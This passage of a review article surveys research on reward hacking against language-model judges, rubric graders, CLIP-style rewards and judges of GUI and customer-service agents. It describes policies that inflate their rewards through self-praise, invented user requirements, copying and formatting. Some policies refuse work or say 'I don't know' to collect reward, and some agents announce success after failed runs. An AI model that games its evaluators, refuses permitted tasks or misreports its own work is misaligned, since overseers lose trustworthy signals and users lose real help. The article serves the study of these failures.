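The policy in the second row trained against an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge that picked the better of two responses. Each response's reward was its win rate against the other seven in its group. Comparing every pair of eight responses takes at least 28 judge calls instead of eight, and training took about six times as long.

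This policy instead rewrote the user's request to include extra requirements that its own response met, and repeatedly claimed that the response was good. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's and mark the other model down for missing them. For hard prompts, the benchmark requires GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before comparing responses, but the policy still won 86.2% of the time. Without the style correction, the policy came first on both parts of the benchmark, with scores of 99.2% and 97.2%.

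The evidence for transfer is narrower than these scores suggest. The two Qwen policies scored much lower on Arena-Hard, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different base models. GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b also come from the same company, so they may share weaknesses that another company's model would not have.

### Similar agreement, opposite results

A static test would not have separated the judges that led to falling gold scores from those that led to rising ones. Liu and colleagues measured each judge's agreement with the gold standard on 738 ordinary responses using Krippendorff's alpha,

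$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. The table multiplies alpha by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Fine-tuned judge | Agreement | Gold score of its policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, no distillation | 86.0 | Fell |
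| 4B, reasoning, distilled | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, distilled | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

The 14-billion-parameter judge was only 1.5 points behind the best reasoning judge. With rubrics that the gold standard wrote for each request, it was slightly ahead, but the policies trained with it still ended up reward hacking. The rubrics helped an untuned version of the same model far more, raising its agreement from 41.7 to 60.9.

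Reasoning alone made little difference. Two judges learned to reason only through reinforcement learning, without seeing the gold standard's reasoning. One of them, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the gold standard as well as the distilled judge half its size, but training a policy against it moved the policy's gold score in the opposite direction from training against the distilled judge.

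The amount of reasoning mattered too. Liu and colleagues distilled 8-billion-parameter judges from shorter versions of the gold standard's reasoning. Judges that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring had an agreement of 79.9, and policies trained with them hacked the reward severely. Judges that wrote about 200 tokens had an agreement of 86.0 and produced stronger policies, but these were still weaker on average than policies trained with the full-length judge, which wrote about 980 tokens. When the judge was an untuned Qwen3-4B that reasoned in its own way, rewards rose rapidly but the gold score improved very little.

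### When the gold standard is fooled too

Gao's experiment treated the gold score as true quality. By that measure, a Llama policy that refused to write an essay and made up a rule was among the best in Liu's study. The researchers read its responses and could tell that it was not. A rising gold score can mean that the policy has improved, or that the judge and the gold standard have the same fault.

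A policy that exploits an error only the training judge makes gets a higher reward without a higher gold score, whereas exploiting an error that both models make raises both scores. Distillation from the gold standard's reasoning may have led the reasoning judges to make the same mistakes as the gold standard, so that the easiest remaining exploits were ones that worked on both. The comparison with the undistilled judges fits this account, as do results from image classifiers, where adversarial examples made on a similarly trained copy did far more damage than those made on an ordinary network.

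Liu and colleagues do not test this account. They conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold standard's reasoning to be effective, which is true if "effective" means a high score from gpt-oss-120b. Human ratings of responses throughout training would show how much of the rise was real, including for the Qwen policies, whose methods remain less clear. Checking a small judge with a larger model is standard practice, but it works least well when the small judge learned from the larger model.

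### Do rubrics narrow the loopholes?

A rubric replaces one overall score with a list of narrower questions, which should make cheating harder because a policy has to satisfy many of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that policies find shortcuts when a complex goal is reduced to a single number, and that explicit criteria leave fewer shortcuts. Liu's rubrics did not prevent hacking, but the judge used them only as guidance and still gave one overall score.

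Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested the fuller version on medical and science questions. The judge decides separately whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share it meets:

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if not. The gold standard was a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which applied the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

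| | GPT-4o-mini as judge | gpt-oss-120b as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, medical | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| Criteria wrongly credited before training, science | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| New credits that the panel rejected in training, medical | 39%, rising to 65% | 15 to 21% |
| New credits that the panel rejected in training, science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19 to 28% |

The weak judge was much more misleading in training than the first two rows suggest, which come from a static test on the untrained policy's responses. By the end of training, the panel judged that about two thirds of what the weak judge newly rewarded in medicine was missing from the responses. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with this judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern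 as the main 7-billion-parameter policy.

Most of these errors were ordinary leniency. The judge might credit a response for naming a drug and its dose when it had named only the drug, accept a claim that the response implied but did not state, or accept a related idea in place of the one required. Each of these three kinds of error made up about a third of 53,447 cases. The strong judge made the same kinds of error in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as often.

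The strong judge here is gpt-oss-120b, the same model that gave full marks to an invented rule in Liu's study. The rubric may explain part of the difference, since a refusal contains almost none of the facts that a medical rubric requires, however well the policy justifies it. Training length may also matter, because the trick in Liu's study took 700 to 1,000 steps to emerge, while the medical results run to about step 450.

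Mahmoud and colleagues also found an easier way to tell when to stop training. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those responses fell when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. The gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The weak judge's reward kept rising until the end of training, so it did not show when to stop.

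Using stronger judges did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. Strong judges preferred the trained policy to the original model when they applied the rubrics, but preferred the original without them. The trained policy's responses were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded responses for including particular content, and few penalised false or unnecessary additions.

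### Planted biases

In an ordinary training run, a judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one the policy has exploited. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added one bias at a time. Their reward was an ordinary judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature, such as certain words, a rigid format, a blessing or self-praise. The ordinary score showed whether the responses were really getting better.

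Six of the eight runs ended in reward hacking. Three of these were on instruction following, where the hacking began at step 116 for favoured words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. The policy did not discover the blessings in that task, perhaps because it almost never wrote one.

Wang and colleagues explain the order by how often the feature accompanied good work early in training. They computed an odds ratio,

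$$\mathrm{OR}=\frac{a/b}{c/d},$$

where $a$ is the number of good responses that have the feature and $b$ the number that lack it, and $c$ and $d$ are the same counts for the other responses. The ratio was 1.09 for the favoured words, 0.86 for the format and 0.53 for self-praise. A feature with a ratio above 1 becomes more common as the policy learns to do the task, before the policy has responded to the bonus at all. Good responses rarely praised themselves, so learning the task at first worked against self-praise.

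Once a policy had discovered a feature, its use of that feature usually rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the small policy to produce. Even when prompted for the format directly, the policy produced it correctly only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

Self-praise did the most damage of the planted biases, although the policy found it last. Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the policy's score there from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. Arena-Hard was a poor guide to such damage. The policy that learned self-praise on the instruction-following task scored 10.5 there, higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained without a planted bias. Wang and colleagues suspect that Arena-Hard's judge also favors self-praise, which would fit the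 benchmark's scores for Liu's policies.

### Changing the criteria during training

Several repairs change how the policy is scored during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each step and scores all responses to a prompt on the remaining criteria, so a template written to satisfy particular criteria earns a high score less reliably. But random removal cannot add a missing criterion, such as a penalty for false claims, or correct a judge that is too lenient on every criterion.

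Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRS*, go further by letting a language-model agent rewrite the scoring system during training, after examining the policy's latest responses and their rewards. In writing and roleplay, this gave the best results under all three judges, 2.1 and 4.8 points above the starting policy, with less reward hacking. A comprehensive but fixed scoring system did not remain reliable. All three judges were models, though, so the gains are open to the same doubt as Liu's gold scores.

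For story writing, *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) combines rubrics introduced in stages with comparisons between pairs of stories. A program measured repetition by counting repeated word sequences, so a story could not improve its score by persuasion. The repetition score rose from 11.5 to 13.6 under an ordinary rubric reward and fell to 7.5 under the new method. Policies trained directly on their own verification signal put stray foreign-language or garbled tokens in the middle of their stories. Pairwise comparison helped keep the stories varied here, but it led to the most successful cheating in Liu's study.

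### Factual questions and answers that look right

Judges can be fooled even on questions with short factual answers, where a wrong name or date is easy to check. *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026) describes an unintended case from a set of training runs with GPT-4o as the judge. At around step 400, one policy's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it had not trained on, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. Only 6.7% of the answers that the judge called correct contained the reference answer, or roughly 6% of all the policy's answers, which was hardly better than before. The policy had learned to use headings, bullet points and bold text, and the judge mistook this style for correctness. Three other models behaved normally, as did the same model with other mixtures of rewards.

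*MEMENTO* (2026), on answering questions about long documents, reports frequent hacking of this sort in early runs. To fix this, the project first screened every answer for hedging, ambiguity, special tokens and excessive length, using simple rules and a separate call to a judge. Answers that failed lost their credit for format. For evaluation, the project switched from Qwen3-14B to a much larger Qwen3 model so that exploits of the training judge would not inflate the results. A judge from another model family would have been a stronger safeguard, because two Qwen3 models may well share errors.

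### Copying instead of answering

A search assistant answers from passages it has retrieved, so a developer can ask something narrower than whether an answer is good, namely what share of its sentences the passages support. A small model trained to check support can supply that number cheaply. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that policies raise it by copying. The passages almost automatically support a sentence taken from them. If $s_c$ and $s_a$ are the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the checker accepts, and $\rho$ is the share of sentences copied, the reward is

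$$R=s_a+\rho\,(s_c-s_a).$$

Suppose the checker accepts 95% of copied sentences and 80% of the policy's own. Copying everything then raises the reward from 0.80 to 0.95 without making the policy better at writing accurate sentences. The reward rises even though the checker judges each sentence correctly. People who labelled a set of answers also found more unsupported sentences among the self-written ones (12.2%) than among the copied ones (1.9%).

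Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward and tested it on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that call for long answers. An empty sentence here is one that the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

| Training | Reward | Text copied | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Match with reference answers |
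|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Each time a penalty blocked one way of gaming the reward, the policy found another. When copying was penalised, it declined to answer nearly two thirds of the questions. GRPO makes this worse because it gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage. Among the sentences in sampled answers whose probability GRPO changed, it raised the probability of 72% of the copied ones, 76% of the well-supported original ones and 59% of the empty ones, so it hardly distinguished good sentences from bad.

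Their fix gives credit only to sentences that are original, add something beyond the question and are supported by the passages. It then compares each sentence with all the others sampled for that question. In an answer with one copied, one empty and one good sentence, ordinary GRPO raised the probability of all three, while the new method raised only the probability of the good one. Across four models and five datasets, the median error rate of original sentences fell by 38%, and answers contained 46% more supported original sentences.

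Two language-model judges also compared whole answers, and they did not prefer any of the policies trained with the older methods to the original model. Those policies had hacked a narrow reward without doing better with these broader judges, whereas Liu's policy had fooled a broad judge that it never trained against. An outside judge can therefore expose reward hacking, unless the same trick also works on that judge.

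### Which errors spread to new questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, asked which of a judge's mistakes affect a model's answers to questions outside the training set. In 814 runs, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer factual questions from memory or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward only when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

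When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy usually memorised it for that question only. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, but on new questions the gap was only 3 points. The multiplication experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* had a similar result when the checker accepted a different wrong answer for each problem. Changes in the form of answers did carry over to new questions. In all eight runs with a grader that favoured long answers, the policy also wrote longer answers to new questions.

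False negatives spread when they fell on one kind of question. At its normal threshold, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70 to 80% of answers, many of them wrong, and its policies never learned to admit ignorance. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until it accepted only 35%. At that setting it rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, including Rome for the Roman Republic, to which it gave a 96% probability of being correct. Llama then refused to name 98% of the 187 former capitals it had known, none of which had appeared in training. The effects on Llama were:

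| What graded the answers | Reward on new questions, by true answers | Known former capitals refused |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 83.7 | 2% |
| Judge, normal threshold | 81.7 | 0% |
| Judge, accepting 50% of answers | 74.3 | 88% |
| Judge, accepting 35% of answers | 69.0 | 98% |
| Agreement among the policy's own earlier answers | 82.9 | 11% |

The rejected answers caused Llama to refuse more often. When the researchers copied another judge's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve capitals, Llama refused to name 31% of the new capitals with none of the twelve rejected, 85% with four rejected and 97% with all twelve rejected. Llama still knew most of the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", policies trained against the four strict judges correctly named 95% of the capitals they had refused to name.

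In the earlier tests with arithmetic checkers, false negatives did little lasting harm because the policy could usually find another way to answer correctly. Here, it could reliably earn reward by saying "I don't know" instead. If a judge rejects seven correct answers in a group of eight and the eighth response is "I don't know", the mean reward is 0.0625 and GRPO gives that response an advantage of +2.65, the same as for a blank response that was the only one a judge accepted. The policy also became stricter than its judge, refusing most of the former capitals the judge would have accepted.

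A developer watching accuracy and the overall refusal rate would probably have missed this, because policies trained with the strict judges refused about as often overall as policies trained with equally frequent random rejections. A larger panel did not help either. A majority of five judges rejected ten or eleven of the twelve capitals, and the policies lost 85% and 95% of the category.

The repair in the table's last row uses no judge. The untrained model answers each question 32 times, and the policy is rewarded for giving the most common answer, or for saying "I don't know" where the answers disagree. On average over both policies and three sets of questions, this method came within 0.2 points of training with the answer key. The method needs short answers that can be counted, so it cannot grade essays.

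## Pretrained models that reward agents in games, robots and browsers

A model that judges essays or proofs sees everything it grades. A model that scores an agent, meaning a policy that acts step by step in a game, a room or a computer, is usually given only a partial record of the agent's actions and their effects, such as the text of a command, a camera image or a log of clicks. It can misread that record, as the judges of text did. It can also read the record correctly and still give the wrong verdict because the evidence that matters is missing from it.

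### A moral classifier in text adventures

In an early experiment, *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) used a pretrained model to steer an agent's choices in 25 text adventures, games in which the player types commands and reads what happens. The games came from Infocom, a 1980s games company. Student annotators spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking where a player could do something good or bad, with a severity from 1 to 3. The games' points were a poor moral guide, since 17.2% of the actions that earned points in expert walkthroughs were immoral.

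The agent had two parts. A small language model proposed commands, and a second network learned by trial and error to estimate $Q(c,a)$, the future points to expect from command $a$ in situation $c$. Hendrycks and colleagues then added a classifier, a language model fine-tuned on short everyday scenarios labelled right or wrong. It read each command as a one-line sentence in the first person and returned an immorality score $f(a)$. If the score passed a threshold $\tau$, the command lost $\gamma=10$ points, which in practice banned it:

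$$Q'(c,a)=Q(c,a)-\gamma\,\mathbf{1}[f(a)>\tau].$$

They compared this with several variants. Some replaced the classifier with the games' annotations, as a source of perfect moral knowledge, and some subtracted 0.5 from the reward when the agent took an immoral action.

| Moral signal | Immorality per episode | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier, raw score with no threshold | 2.42 | 3.08% |
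| Classifier lowers the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier bans commands | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Annotations lower the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Annotations ban commands | 0.13 | 3.52% |

The classifier cut immorality by 39% with almost no loss of progress. Replacing it with perfect knowledge of which actions were immoral cut immorality by 96%, so most of the harm that remained came from the classifier's mistakes. It had scored only 63.4% on a hard test of moral judgement, and its input didn't include the situation, such as who owned a lamp the agent was taking. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a moral signal in the reward has an advantage here because it can reflect an action's consequences.

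The paper discusses robustness only in terms of noise. The threshold discards weak and unreliable scores, and without it the agent made less progress and did more harm. The experiments did not include a search for commands that would fool the classifier. Banning flagged commands still creates some pressure toward commands that fool it, because the agent takes the most rewarding command that remains. If the game rewards theft, that command may be a theft whose wording the classifier failed to flag. The pressure was slight in these games, where the agents finished less than 4% of the story.

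### A picture compared with a sentence

By 2023 researchers were using pretrained models as the whole reward. The usual choice was CLIP, a model with two encoders. One turns a picture into a list of numbers (a vector), and the other does the same for a sentence. Training gives matching pictures and captions vectors that point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, took the cosine of the angle between the two vectors as the reward:

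$$R(s)=\frac{\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\cdot\mathrm{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))}{\|\mathrm{CLIP}_L(l)\|\;\|\mathrm{CLIP}_I(\psi(s))\|},$$

where $l$ is a description of the task and $\psi(s)$ is a picture of the state $s$. The reward is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Nobody has to label anything. To teach a simulated humanoid robot to kneel, the researchers wrote "a humanoid robot kneeling" and ran an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

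Rocamonde and colleagues tried eight poses. One of them watched 100 runs of each and counted a run as a success if the robot held the pose at least half the time. The robot succeeded every time at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of runs and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Standing on one leg may be impossible for the simulated robot because it has round feet. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not distinguish hands on hips or crossed arms from plain standing. If so, a robot that just stood there received about as much reward as one that held the pose described.

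The reward also responded to things that had nothing to do with the task. With the simulator's default graphics, the robot learned to kneel in 36% of runs. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle to 100%. To reduce such effects, the researchers added a second sentence describing the neutral state, "a humanoid robot". Let $\mathbf g$, $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf s$ be the vectors for the goal, the neutral sentence and the picture, each scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf b$ and $\mathbf g$. The corrected reward is

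$$R_{\text{reg}}(s)=1-\tfrac12\big\|\alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L\mathbf s+(1-\alpha)\mathbf s-\mathbf g\big\|^2.$$

With $\alpha=0$ the reward is the cosine similarity, because $\frac12\|\mathbf s-\mathbf g\|^2=1-\mathbf s\cdot\mathbf g$ for vectors of length 1. As $\alpha$ grows, the reward depends less on anything off the line from "robot" to "robot kneeling", such as the background. For kneeling, the correction brought the reward closer to human labels, most of all with small CLIP models.

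The robot learned to kneel only when the largest of four CLIP models supplied the reward. With the other three, its success rate was zero. When tested against human labels on stored pictures, however, the models improved smoothly with size, so that test did not show how large a model the robot would need to learn.

Rocamonde and colleagues warned that the reward will be misspecified if the sentence describing the task leaves out something the person wants or if the model generalises badly. They expected omissions to become more likely with more complex tasks, which are hard to describe in one sentence, and called independent monitoring of the trained agents crucial. They described large models as "remarkably robust" rewards on the evidence that most tasks worked with little tuning, but left robustness against an agent's optimisation pressure to future work.

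Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, came closer to testing that. At Google DeepMind they trained agents to find, lift and move objects in a simulated house and to open apps on a simulated phone. Their reward compared the picture $o$ with a whole list of possible goals:

$$p(l\mid o)=\frac{e^{f(o)\cdot g(l)/\tau}}{\sum_{l'}e^{f(o)\cdot g(l')/\tau}},\qquad r=\mathbf{1}[\,p(l\mid o)>\beta\,],$$

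where $f$ and $g$ are the picture and text encoders, $\tau$ now sets how sharply the formula favours the best match, and $\beta$ is a threshold. The simulators recorded when an agent had really reached its goal, and this true reward rose along with CLIP's. A gap between the two remained, but Baumli and colleagues saw no reward hacking within their training budget.

Parts of the design probably helped. An episode ended as soon as CLIP gave a reward, so the agent could be rewarded for a false positive only once per episode. Opening an app also changes the entire screen, so it is easy to recognise. But the formula makes the probabilities over the listed goals add up to 1, so a picture that shows none of the goals can still get a high probability for the one it resembles most.

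In these experiments, a reward model's accuracy on a static test was a fair guide to how well it would train agents. Larger models, up to 1.4 billion parameters, classified stored runs more accurately and also produced better agents.

### Paid for falling off cliffs

Results were worse on longer tasks. Huang, Liu and colleagues at the University of Melbourne (*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, 2024) used three games where the true reward is rare: Montezuma's Revenge, a hard Atari adventure; Minigrid, a set of grid mazes; and Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. Each had an expert's walkthrough in plain sentences. An image-text model, fine-tuned on expert play, gave the agent extra reward whenever its play seemed to match the current sentence. The table gives game scores, and "curiosity" is a standard bonus for seeing something new.

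| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Curiosity | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Image-text model, current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Image-text model, recent changes | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Current frame, repaired | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Current frame, repaired, with curiosity | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

In Minigrid and Crafter, agents with either unrepaired image-text reward did clearly worse than agents with no extra reward at all.

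To find out why, Huang and colleagues took matching pairs of gameplay and instructions and altered them so that they no longer matched. They reversed the gameplay, negated the instruction, swapped two steps or removed one. The models still gave the altered pairs high scores. Cosine similarity responds to shared content, and "take the red pill" has most of its content in common with "take the blue pill". It is also largely insensitive to order, so an agent that services a machine and then switches it off can score about the same as one that safely switches it off first. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the first task is to fetch a key and leave the room, agents collected rewards all over the room, even for falling off cliffs. They drifted toward the easiest actions that earned rewards, such as walking in one direction.

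Huang and colleagues then added errors to a perfect reward. One version left out $x$% of the rewards for completed steps. Another rewarded every completed step but added one-time bonuses of 0.1 at places covering $x$% of the map. The bonuses did more damage. Each bonus was small, but a map has many more places than a walkthrough has steps, so the same $x$ produced more errors in the second version.

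In their explanation, a reward for progress in a long task signals how close the agent is to the goal. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and each step of delay multiplies the value by $\delta$, a state $T$ steps away is worth $\delta^T$. Suppose an agent is 150 steps from the goal, but the reward model has wrongly marked an instruction as completed, so the agent seems to be only 50 steps away. With $\delta=0.99$, the state seems to be worth 0.61 but is really worth 0.22. The agent learns to go there, and later has to return and carry out the instruction it skipped. A missed reward instead makes a good state look worse than it is, so the agent loses a hint but isn't drawn to a state that doesn't help.

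The formal version uses an estimate $h(s)$ of each state's value and calls it pessimistic if, for every state,

$$h(s)\le\max_a\Big(r(s,a)+\delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(s')\big]\Big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. In other words, no state looks better than the best that the agent can get by moving on from it. In the example, the next state toward the goal is worth about 0.22, so a value of 0.61 breaks the condition. Huang and colleagues show that such overestimates raise the upper bound on how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy, while false negatives leave that bound alone. This is a separate mechanism from the one in GRPO, where a lone accepted response outweighs each of the rejected ones. The researchers concede that games with such rare rewards may exaggerate the effect, and that paying for partly correct play can sometimes help an agent to explore.

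Their repair pays for each instruction only once, and only if the similarity $p(l\mid\text{play})$ exceeds a threshold $\hat q$ set on known correct examples. It also subtracts $p(l)$, the share of the time in the previous round of play that the model counted the instruction as fulfilled:

$$r=\max\big(\mathbf{1}[\,p(l\mid\text{play})\ge\hat q\,]-p(l),\,0\big).$$

A signal that fires 30% of the time gives a reward of 0.7, and one that fires nearly always gives almost none. Because of this subtraction, the reward from a false positive shrinks as the agent exploits it more. Huang and colleagues tested the method in full training runs, and it helped in two of the three games. In Crafter, the agents remained far behind agents that received no extra reward.

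### What the judge of a computer session can see

Most recent work of this kind is about agents that operate browsers, phones and desktop programs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes runs of 50 to 200 steps in which the agent typically gets a single reward at the end. The most reliable scorer is a script that inspects the result, for example by checking whether a refund is in the database. But someone has to write a script for every task, so developers often have a language model decide whether the agent succeeded by reading the trajectory, which is the record of the agent's actions, screens and messages.

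Hu and colleagues separate the state of the computer, which includes files, settings and databases, from the observations that the agent receives. A judge that works from observations must give the same verdict, up to chance, whenever two states produce the same observations. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how easily a test can hide this. The test used a simulated support desk with scripted correct runs, and added one fault at a time. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge with 14 billion parameters, given only the customer's request and that reply, flagged 34 to 76% of them, which looks like partial success. But it had exactly the same text in front of it for the faultless runs, so it flagged those just as often. Mohammadi therefore recommends a measure called paired discrimination,

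$$P(\text{flag}\mid\text{fault})-P(\text{flag}\mid\text{same run without the fault}),$$

which is zero here. When the same model had the whole record and an instruction to check each step, it caught every fault of these four types and flagged none of 100 faultless runs.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 customer-service runs by eight model families on tau2-bench, which checks the final database. In 36% of the 1,730 failed runs, the agent ended by announcing that it had done the job. A judge gives such a run too much credit when it accepts the agent's account over the recorded outcome. Judges' completion scores were 0.27 to 0.36 higher for runs with confident closing phrases, whether or not the agent had succeeded.

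Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge ranks a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Five judges with a range of prompts never scored above 0.65. The prompts included a checklist, an instruction to go through the run turn by turn, and the benchmark's own specification of the correct result. One version removed the agent's messages and kept only the customer's requests and the tools' outputs. On AppWorld, a benchmark whose agents call apps and write no closing message, the best score was 0.54, and the judges tended to credit long, busy sequences of calls. So confident language is only one of the surface signs that mislead judges, and removing it doesn't make them reliable.

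Step-by-step checking worked perfectly for Mohammadi and hardly at all for Advani. The difference is probably due to Mohammadi's scripted support desk, because a single fault in an otherwise correct run is easier to spot than errors among an agent's own half-finished actions. The judges also differed, and Advani's, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now more than a year old.

*AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes a web agent that failed several times to filter a list, then stated in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge, GPT-4o, repeated the claim in its own reasoning and passed the run. In January 2026, other researchers also reported that an agent's narration can lead judges to pass failed runs.

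False successes made up 45% of failures in tau2-bench's airline tasks and 47% in its retail tasks, but 3% in telecom, where a simulated customer could see the state of the device. Advani also trained a simple classifier on word frequencies, which reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks, and recommends it for monitoring finished agents. It would probably fail quickly as a reward, since a policy could fool it just by changing its vocabulary.

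Average accuracy can still look reassuring. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested 30 judges on 931 runs of phone agents. A judge chosen for its results on five benchmarks was 86 to 92% accurate on each of four benchmarks held out in turn. Some errors were false negatives. Judges relied too much on the last screenshot, or rejected a run because a changed setting wasn't visible.

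### A rubric learned from true outcomes

A developer can try to use examples to correct a judge that relies on the wrong signs of success. In August 2026, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues did this in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* without changing the judge's weights. Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, served as both agent and judge. The judge started with a general-purpose rubric and graded a batch of runs whose true outcomes the benchmark had recorded. A language model then read the runs that the judge had graded wrongly, along with their true outcomes, and rewrote the rubric to describe the visible signs of success or failure. A new rubric stayed in the pool if the judge's grades under it matched the true outcomes in a separate validation set at least as well as they did under the best rubric so far.

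After about 200 gradings, the winning rubric for tau-bench, an earlier version of Advani's benchmark, had five criteria covering authentication, order verification, fulfilment of the request, tool errors and clear communication. Quinn and colleagues froze the rubric and tested it on 62 runs, 52 of them failures, from held-out tasks.

| Judge on tau-bench | Failed runs passed, of 52 | Successful runs passed, of 10 | Accuracy |
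|---|---|---|---|
| General rubric | 9 | 2 | 72.6% |
| General rubric with four worked examples | 17 | 3 | 61.3% |
| Learned rubric | 6 | 2 | 77.4% |
| Rejecting everything | 0 | 0 | 83.9% |

The learned rubric passed a third fewer failed runs than the general rubric. The difference is only three runs, too few to be statistically significant ($p=0.248$), but they are the kind of failure a rubric should catch. In one, the agent told the customer it had booked the flight even though the booking tool had returned an error about the payment amount. The general rubric passed this run with high confidence. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the gain was smaller, with wrongly passed runs falling from 23 to 22 out of 47.

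Quinn and colleagues treat the false positive rate as the most important figure, because a false pass puts a broken agent into use while a false fail leads to a retry. In training, the share of successful runs that pass also matters. The learned rubric passed eight runs on tau-bench, six of which were failures, so a policy trained on its verdicts would get three quarters of its rewards for failing. The rubric's true positive rate of 20% is above its false positive rate of 11.5%, which would be enough for slow learning if its errors were random. But its over-crediting isn't random, and an agent can learn to exploit it by writing a confident closing message. The rubric has only been tested on a fixed set of runs, not on an agent training against it.

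### Four remedies, and how far training has tested them

The simplest change is to require a higher probability before accepting the judge's "yes". Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, trained a robot arm to stack blocks, open books, wipe a whiteboard, scoop snacks and draw circles. Their judge received 16 frames of each attempt. In a hand-labelled sample of 40 attempts, its plain yes-or-no answers passed 8 of the 18 failures. They then counted an attempt as a success only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and report that this removed a substantial share of the false positives.

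A threshold moves the bar without changing what the judge looks at, so an attempt that misleads the judge badly enough still passes.

Guo and colleagues did use the threshold in training, for two rounds. In each round the robot made 50 real attempts at every type of task, and a video model that predicts what the cameras would show generated 500 imagined ones. The judge picked out the imagined successes, and the policy learned to imitate them together with the real ones. Its success rate on the real robot rose from 46% to 74% after the first round and 87% after the second, compared with 75% after two rounds for a policy that imitated only its real successes. The judge therefore helped, but two rounds of imitation give a policy far less opportunity to exploit a judge's errors than hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning do.

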